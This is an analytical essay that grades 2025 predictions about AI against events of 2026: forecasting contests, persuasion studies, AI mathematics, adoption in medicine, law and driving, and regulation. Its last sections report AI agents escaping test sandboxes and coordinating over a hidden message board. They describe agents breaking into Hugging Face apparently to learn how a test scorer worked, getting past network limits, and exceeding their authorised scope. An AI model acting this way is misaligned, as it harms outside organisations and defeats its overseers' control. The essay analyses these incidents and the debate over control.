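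### The first AI to win a Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the spring Cup, people had taken the top two places and an AI the third. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot and says he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It finished ahead of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

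The Cup has hundreds of entrants, but anyone can enter, so they are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The summer Cup included questions on the price of Brent crude, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Cup as having about fifty questions, some on geopolitics, such as Nepal's elections and an American attack on Iran. The scoring rewards whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which gives a bot that checks the news all day an advantage that has little to do with judgement.

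Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict contests. The writer, a skilled forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. He changed his mind partly because of how much research an AI can do. He says it does a week of his work in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board.

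This is probably the best argument against the comparison with chess. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that the calculations in a forecast are simple, but people have time to read only a small part of the relevant documents. A human team can give the reading to an AI, as top forecasters already do, but that goes beyond the "simple automated tools" in the prediction.

The forecasting prediction has **held so far**. It was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and the best evidence shows a tie. A prediction that AI would not *match* trained people would have failed in 2026, and without the word "trained", the Cup would be strong evidence against the prediction. Because the camps disagreed about this claim, the result gives the normal-technology view some support. But the professionals' lead fell from 20 points to less than one in about a year, so the prediction may not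 hold through 2027.

All these tests also cover events only a few weeks or months away. Alexander thinks AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November, he lists what remains unproven. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts there told him that AI had since improved on these questions but was still behind top superforecasters. Nobody knows how well AI forecasts events decades ahead. Governments would want both conditional and long-range forecasts.

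### Is a donation against the donor's interest?

The AI Futures Project suggested that AI could become more persuasive than the best people, asking whether somebody who had only seen their own village could have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. Results from 2026 suggest that AI can surpass them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

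Debate champions and canvassers clearly count as trained humans. We can't tell from AI's threefold lead how many people changed their behaviour, since it could mean 3% against 1% or 60% against 20%. But it is a large lead over professionals, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that skilled persuaders are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

Whether the result refutes the prediction depends on the words "against their own self-interest". On a narrow economic definition, someone who gives away £10 is £10 worse off, so the AI won at the task in question. Most donors would disagree, as would Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already dismissed an earlier experiment with charitable bonuses. Their prediction concerns persuasion more like a con artist's than a fundraiser's.

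An older experiment, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), comes closer to what a con artist does. It paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them by chat. The persuader was either a person with a cash incentive or an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the persuaders pushed wrong answers, quiz takers followed the AI more often than they followed the people, which cost them money. They therefore acted against their own interest, though unknowingly. But the human persuaders had no special training, so Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the experiment doesn't test their claim about trained humans.

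The persuasion prediction is therefore **too vague to grade**, because fair graders could agree on every fact above and still disagree about what counts as self-interest. The reasoning behind the prediction has done worse than the prediction. A paid quiz with professional persuaders would settle much of the question at little risk, but it would not show whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

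### Mathematics, enzymes and the word "independently"

The two camps' joint essay forecast that in early 2029 AI probably would not be able to discover new science independently. AI systems rarely lose an ability for good, so one clear case before then would be enough to refute the forecast. The closest cases so far have been in mathematics.

According to Planned Obsolescence, formal proof checkers had verified AI agents' answers to more than a dozen open questions by August 2026. A proof checker is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, which removes the usual worry that a plausible argument hides a mistake. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, and decide whether the result is new and worth having.

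The volume then grew quickly. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) mentions a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one special family of geometric objects. The Hodge proof did not follow the standard procedure. The 722 manuscripts are therefore claims, and the ones with machine-checked proofs deserve much more confidence than the rest.

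The Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859, is the most famous case. In late November thezvi reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Lean version of Claude and Levent Alpoge's proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A shorter proof helps people understand why the result is true, but Lean can check a long one just as strictly. If the proof holds up, it shows how badly forecasters can misjudge AI. Earlier in the summer they had given AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten.

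The proof does not settle the joint forecast because it has a human co-author. The smaller results are better evidence that the agents worked independently. The agents were answering questions that people had already asked, but that should not disqualify the results, since mathematicians give full credit to whoever proves a conjecture, even if somebody else posed it a century earlier.

The sciences that depend on experiments have produced nothing as clear. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then ran the headline *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A research group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude benefited from years of other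 people's laboratory work and did not make the discovery independently. A proof checker cannot settle this dispute, because it concerns who contributed the idea. Agents also fell short at open-ended machine learning research.

The joint forecast is not yet testable as a whole, because its date is early 2029 and there is little evidence from experimental science. It already looks wrong for mathematics, unless "independently" requires the AI to choose its own questions or "science" excludes mathematics. Both camps signed it, so its failure would favour neither.

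## High-stakes uses, regulation and control

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would spread slowly in safety-critical work for the foreseeable future. Such work includes medicine, law and driving, where mistakes reach patients, clients and pedestrians because no equivalent of a proof checker catches them first. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor added that keeping AI under control did not seem particularly hard.

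The claim about slow spread concerns decisions, not whole professions, so a high figure for "AI in medicine" may have no bearing on it.

### Doctors' chatbots and approved devices

In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share of doctors who used AI for anything at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, while the share who asked a chatbot to help with a diagnosis stayed near 12%. Other evidence suggests much higher use for diagnosis and treatment. OpenEvidence, a company whose chatbot answers clinical questions from medical journals, claimed in July 2025 that more than 40% of American doctors used it daily. The company has an interest in reporting a high number, and one quick search probably counts as daily use. Even so, the share of doctors who use chatbots for diagnosis is probably above 12% by now.

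Companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that detects strokes on brain scans. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 entries by mid-2025, about three quarters of them in radiology. The list covers devices that companies may sell and doesn't show how much hospitals use them. Doctors don't need anyone's permission to type a patient's symptoms into a general chatbot, although no regulator has reviewed the chatbot for that purpose.

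The law therefore slows the most tested tools and barely affects the least tested. This supports the AI Futures Project's argument that bold individuals set the pace of adoption. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor as long as doctors still make the decisions, but a doctor who always follows the chatbot has effectively stopped doing so. The surveys measure chatbot use, not how often doctors overrule the answers.

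Utah has come closest to officially handing medical decisions to AI. Politico reported in January 2026 that the state was letting an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The state excluded painkillers and drugs for attention disorders, and doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Renewals are among the safest medical decisions because a doctor has already chosen the drug. The staged start also fits the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If many states copied Utah within two or three years and moved on to new prescriptions, their claim would be hard to defend.

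An Illinois law of August 2025, by contrast, forbids AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions but lets therapists use it for administrative work. This matches almost exactly the distinction between low-risk tasks and risky decisions.

### What clients get from lawyers who use AI

According to the AI Futures Project's figures, lawyers adopted AI quickly. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI can make legal outputs, such as motions and contracts, much cheaper without reducing what clients pay for outcomes, such as a settled dispute.

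Part of their case concerns who may give legal help. American states forbid unlicensed people to apply the law to someone's particular circumstances. More than 70% of defendants in debt collection cases lose because they never respond. New York has a tick-box form for responding, but one of the boxes is for invoking "laches" (a defence based on the other side's delay). The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in the form. A federal judge protected the scheme, but an appeals court later removed the protection. A chatbot could give the same help, but it is unclear whether that would be legal.

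Utah and Arizona provide something close to an experiment on this barrier. Both states began allowing businesses partly owned by non-lawyers to offer legal services. Arizona kept its rules loose, and the number of authorised businesses grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah's supreme court raised the entry requirements, and the number there fell from 39 to 11, although the state's regulator had received only twenty complaints in total. Regulation clearly controls how quickly these businesses spread, and a court can speed that up or slow it down.

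The adversarial system is a separate obstacle. In discovery, the stage where each side must hand over documents, computers made every page cheaper to search. Lawyers responded by requesting more pages and overwhelming the other side with their own. One trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties hand over more than a thousand pages for each page that appears at trial. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence on discovery is thin. Merger agreements, where lawyers are less openly adversarial, still grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016.

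If AI makes lawsuits cheap, the number of cases courts can resolve will be limited by how many judges can handle. Curl and colleagues cite a scholar who expects two to five times as much litigation. He calculates that giving the federal courts all the money now spent on civil legal aid would raise their capacity by at most 30%.

This is a good argument that AI's benefits will come slowly, but a weak one that lawyers will adopt AI slowly, because each side in a contest has to use whatever the other side uses. Some lawyers have clearly adopted it too fast. By the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued several hundred court cases involving material that AI had invented, often citations to cases that don't exist. Filing a brief is consequential, and those lawyers (and some people representing themselves) did it without checking. Judges have fined many of them, which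 is how ordinary institutions correct mistakes, but the courts did not prevent the mistakes.

Ordinary clients may benefit soonest from AI that handles lawyers' paperwork rather than their legal judgement. A 2017 survey that Curl and colleagues use found that lawyers collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day, because finding clients and doing paperwork took up much of the rest. At the average rate of $260 an hour, that is $416 a day. If AI took over enough of the paperwork to double the paid hours, a lawyer could charge $130 an hour and earn the same.

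### Driverless cars

Driving is the high-stakes task that AI most clearly does alone. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, and Waymo reported more than 400,000 in February 2026, across six American metropolitan areas. The fleet was about 3,000 cars in December 2025. Dividing the February rides by the December fleet gives roughly 19 rides per car per day. Also in December, Waymo had to change the cars' software because some had driven past stopped school buses.

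Uber handled about 36 million trips a day worldwide in mid-2025, including deliveries, or about 630 for every Waymo ride. Waymo's rides were doubling about every 14 months, and at that pace they would reach a tenth of Uber's 2025 volume around the end of 2032. To meet Waymo's target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026, rides would have to double about every eight months, and at that pace they would reach a tenth of Uber's 2025 volume in 2030. Either date fits slow diffusion, because the technology has already been in development for twenty years. But driverless cars may stop being a good example of slow diffusion within five or six years.

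Legal requirements explain part of the pace of Waymo's expansion. The company needed permits from two California agencies, and New York State still required a person at the wheel when it began testing in New York City in 2025. Arizona and Texas required far less, but Waymo also expanded there one city at a time. Mapping, cost and the need to find errors such as those involving school buses probably mattered more.

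### Was law the speed limit?

The European Union's AI Act looked like the law most likely to slow high-stakes uses of AI. It imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and education. Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that other safety rules already cover. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

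So the duties cannot have directly held back European firms in 2025 or 2026, though some firms may have waited to see what the rules would require. If European banks and employers still don't hand such decisions to AI before December 2027, something other than the Act is stopping them.

The new American state laws mostly regulate the companies that develop the most advanced models, not the hospitals or banks that use them. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their plans for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Developers must report losing control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceives them in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that breaks into another company's servers would not clearly qualify. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January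 2027, and WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November.

The federal government faced opposing pressures. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes how the idea of an AI race with China is a reason to leave American companies alone, but also ties their work to national security and so gives the government a reason to review and license their models. The conflict peaked in June and July 2026. On 29 September, Donald Trump signed the resulting White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These promises are not legally binding, and Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*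 describes them as a pledge to "self-police". On 4 October, Gizmodo reported, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists a proposal for hard limits, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, dated 23 September.

Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that law slows AI in risky work, but the slowing came mostly from older laws on professional licensing, malpractice, device approval and driving permits. Laws written for AI had hardly begun to have an effect.

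### The May 2026 case against licences

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued against the stricter options in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They compare limits on powerful models with the control of nuclear weapons, which required a treaty, international inspectors and decades of diplomacy. That control worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, and AI has no similar chokepoint. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting the best would delay access to their capabilities by only that long. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to require licenses for releases and restrict open models, which anyone can download.

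They also point to restrictions that went too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The government treated encryption software as a controlled export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials later undid the encryption restrictions, and online shopping and banking came to rely on encryption.

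Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred defence is resilience. Automated tools have outperformed people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders benefited because they could run the tools on their own systems first. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that teenagers could take down major websites during a period of the early internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They would fund AI-assisted testing of those systems and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They blame the lack of progress on a federal government that struggles with ordinary lawmaking. This may be a weak point in their plan, which needs many agencies to cooperate and is therefore hard to count on under such a government.

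The essay is about misuse, in which a person uses an AI system against someone else. Two months after it came out, the main problem was AI systems that attacked without being told to.

### Agents that reached outside systems

OpenAI tests its agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep their actions from reaching the outside world. OpenAI says it also meant to keep agents isolated from one another in most tests. During training runs in May and June for research models it did not plan to release, a message board emerged among the agents.

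In July, hundreds of these agents reached the internet during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had reduced the model's guardrails because it believed the environment was isolated, and that OpenAI said the model was looking for secret information to help it cheat on the test. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

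Other disclosures followed. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's on 31 July, and *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists Google's.

| Disclosed in 2026 | What happened | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| July, OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
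| 30 July, Anthropic | Three models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests since April | Halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| 18 September, Google | Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May | Disclosed it four months later |
| By 25 September, OpenAI | On 20 September an agent in training got past network limits and queried an outside chatbot | Paused other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models |
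| 28 September, OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Shelved the public release planned for October |

The Press Trust of India reported the September pause, and Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its added safeguards. Thezvi writes in *What Also Happened* that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations that its models might have affected them. He also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of security incidents between them, though that figure counts cases under investigation, not confirmed break-ins.

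### Careless companies or uncontainable systems

Much of the evidence from July points to carelessness. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how two employees warned executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to meet release dates. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts would look better if carelessness were not the cause, called the problem "in some sense" specific to OpenAI and cited its bad security and sloppy training, though he thought its rivals were not much better.

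Marcus (2026) goes further in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, saying that the "so-called rogue agents" did what they were programmed to do. He wants OpenAI to replace its management and thinks the board should be liable if it does nothing. If anyone sues the company over the harm, he expects high punitive damages, and he compares the case to the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank. On this view, the summer's events were a bad industrial accident, and the usual responses followed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence and the full details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Thezvi, usually a harsh critic, thinks OpenAI has acted much more responsibly since.

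The September escape is harder to explain this way. By then OpenAI had already paused once, tightened its controls and drawn the whole industry's attention, and a model still escaped. Thezvi also notes that the agents in July had only an extremely narrow connection to the internet and found ways around it, so OpenAI had applied at least some of the access limits that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Four companies have now disclosed escapes, including Meta, which DT Next adds to the list.

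David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, argues that the company fixes problems only after they appear. According to Tom's Hardware, he cites a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent. He wants AI companies to build in redundancy, as aviation and nuclear power do. Those industries learned to do this through accidents that killed thousands, and he thinks an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single meltdown.

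The incidents also count against two steps in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They wrote that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, but the model behind the Hugging Face attack was never on sale. They also expected markets to punish companies with poorly controlled AI, but customers can't reject a model they have never used, and OpenAI's reported revenue kept rising through the summer.

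By their own three tests from May, licensing for dangerous experiments now looks less extraordinary than it did. The harm has happened, so a rule would no longer rest on anticipation alone. It would also apply to the companies whose agents caused the harm, rather than to toolmakers whose customers might misuse their products. Whether it passed the third test, that it come through ordinary lawmaking, would depend on how a government adopted it. Their point that rivals catch up within months also matters less here, because a company that makes its own experiments safer prevents its own accidents whatever its rivals do.

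Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded on 14 September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which at more than 13,000 words is their longest treatment of safety since the original essay. They call their position a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities and contrast it with the view, common among safety researchers, that the incidents are mainly a crisis of alignment. The second OpenAI escape happened six days after the essay came out.

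### Grading the two claims

The claim that AI spreads slowly in high-consequence tasks has held so far. AI drives a few thousand cars and, in one state, renews some prescriptions, but people still make nearly all the decisions that can ruin or end a life. The best counterexample is the lawyers who filed citations invented by AI, and doctors' private use of chatbots could become a better one. The claim does not cover military uses.

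The claim about control is graded **mixed** because it depends on what "hard" means. The July escape does not refute it as a claim about engineering, since the agents escaped from a company that had ignored warnings about its monitoring, but it has failed as a claim about what companies would manage in practice. By September, even a company on high alert could not contain its own model. The two camps disagreed about this in 2025, so the result is evidence for the fast-takeoff camp's safety worries, though not for its dates. Whether control needs a scientific breakthrough is still open. A year of testing stronger models with no further escapes would considerably strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, while another escape after OpenAI's new safeguards would largely refute it.
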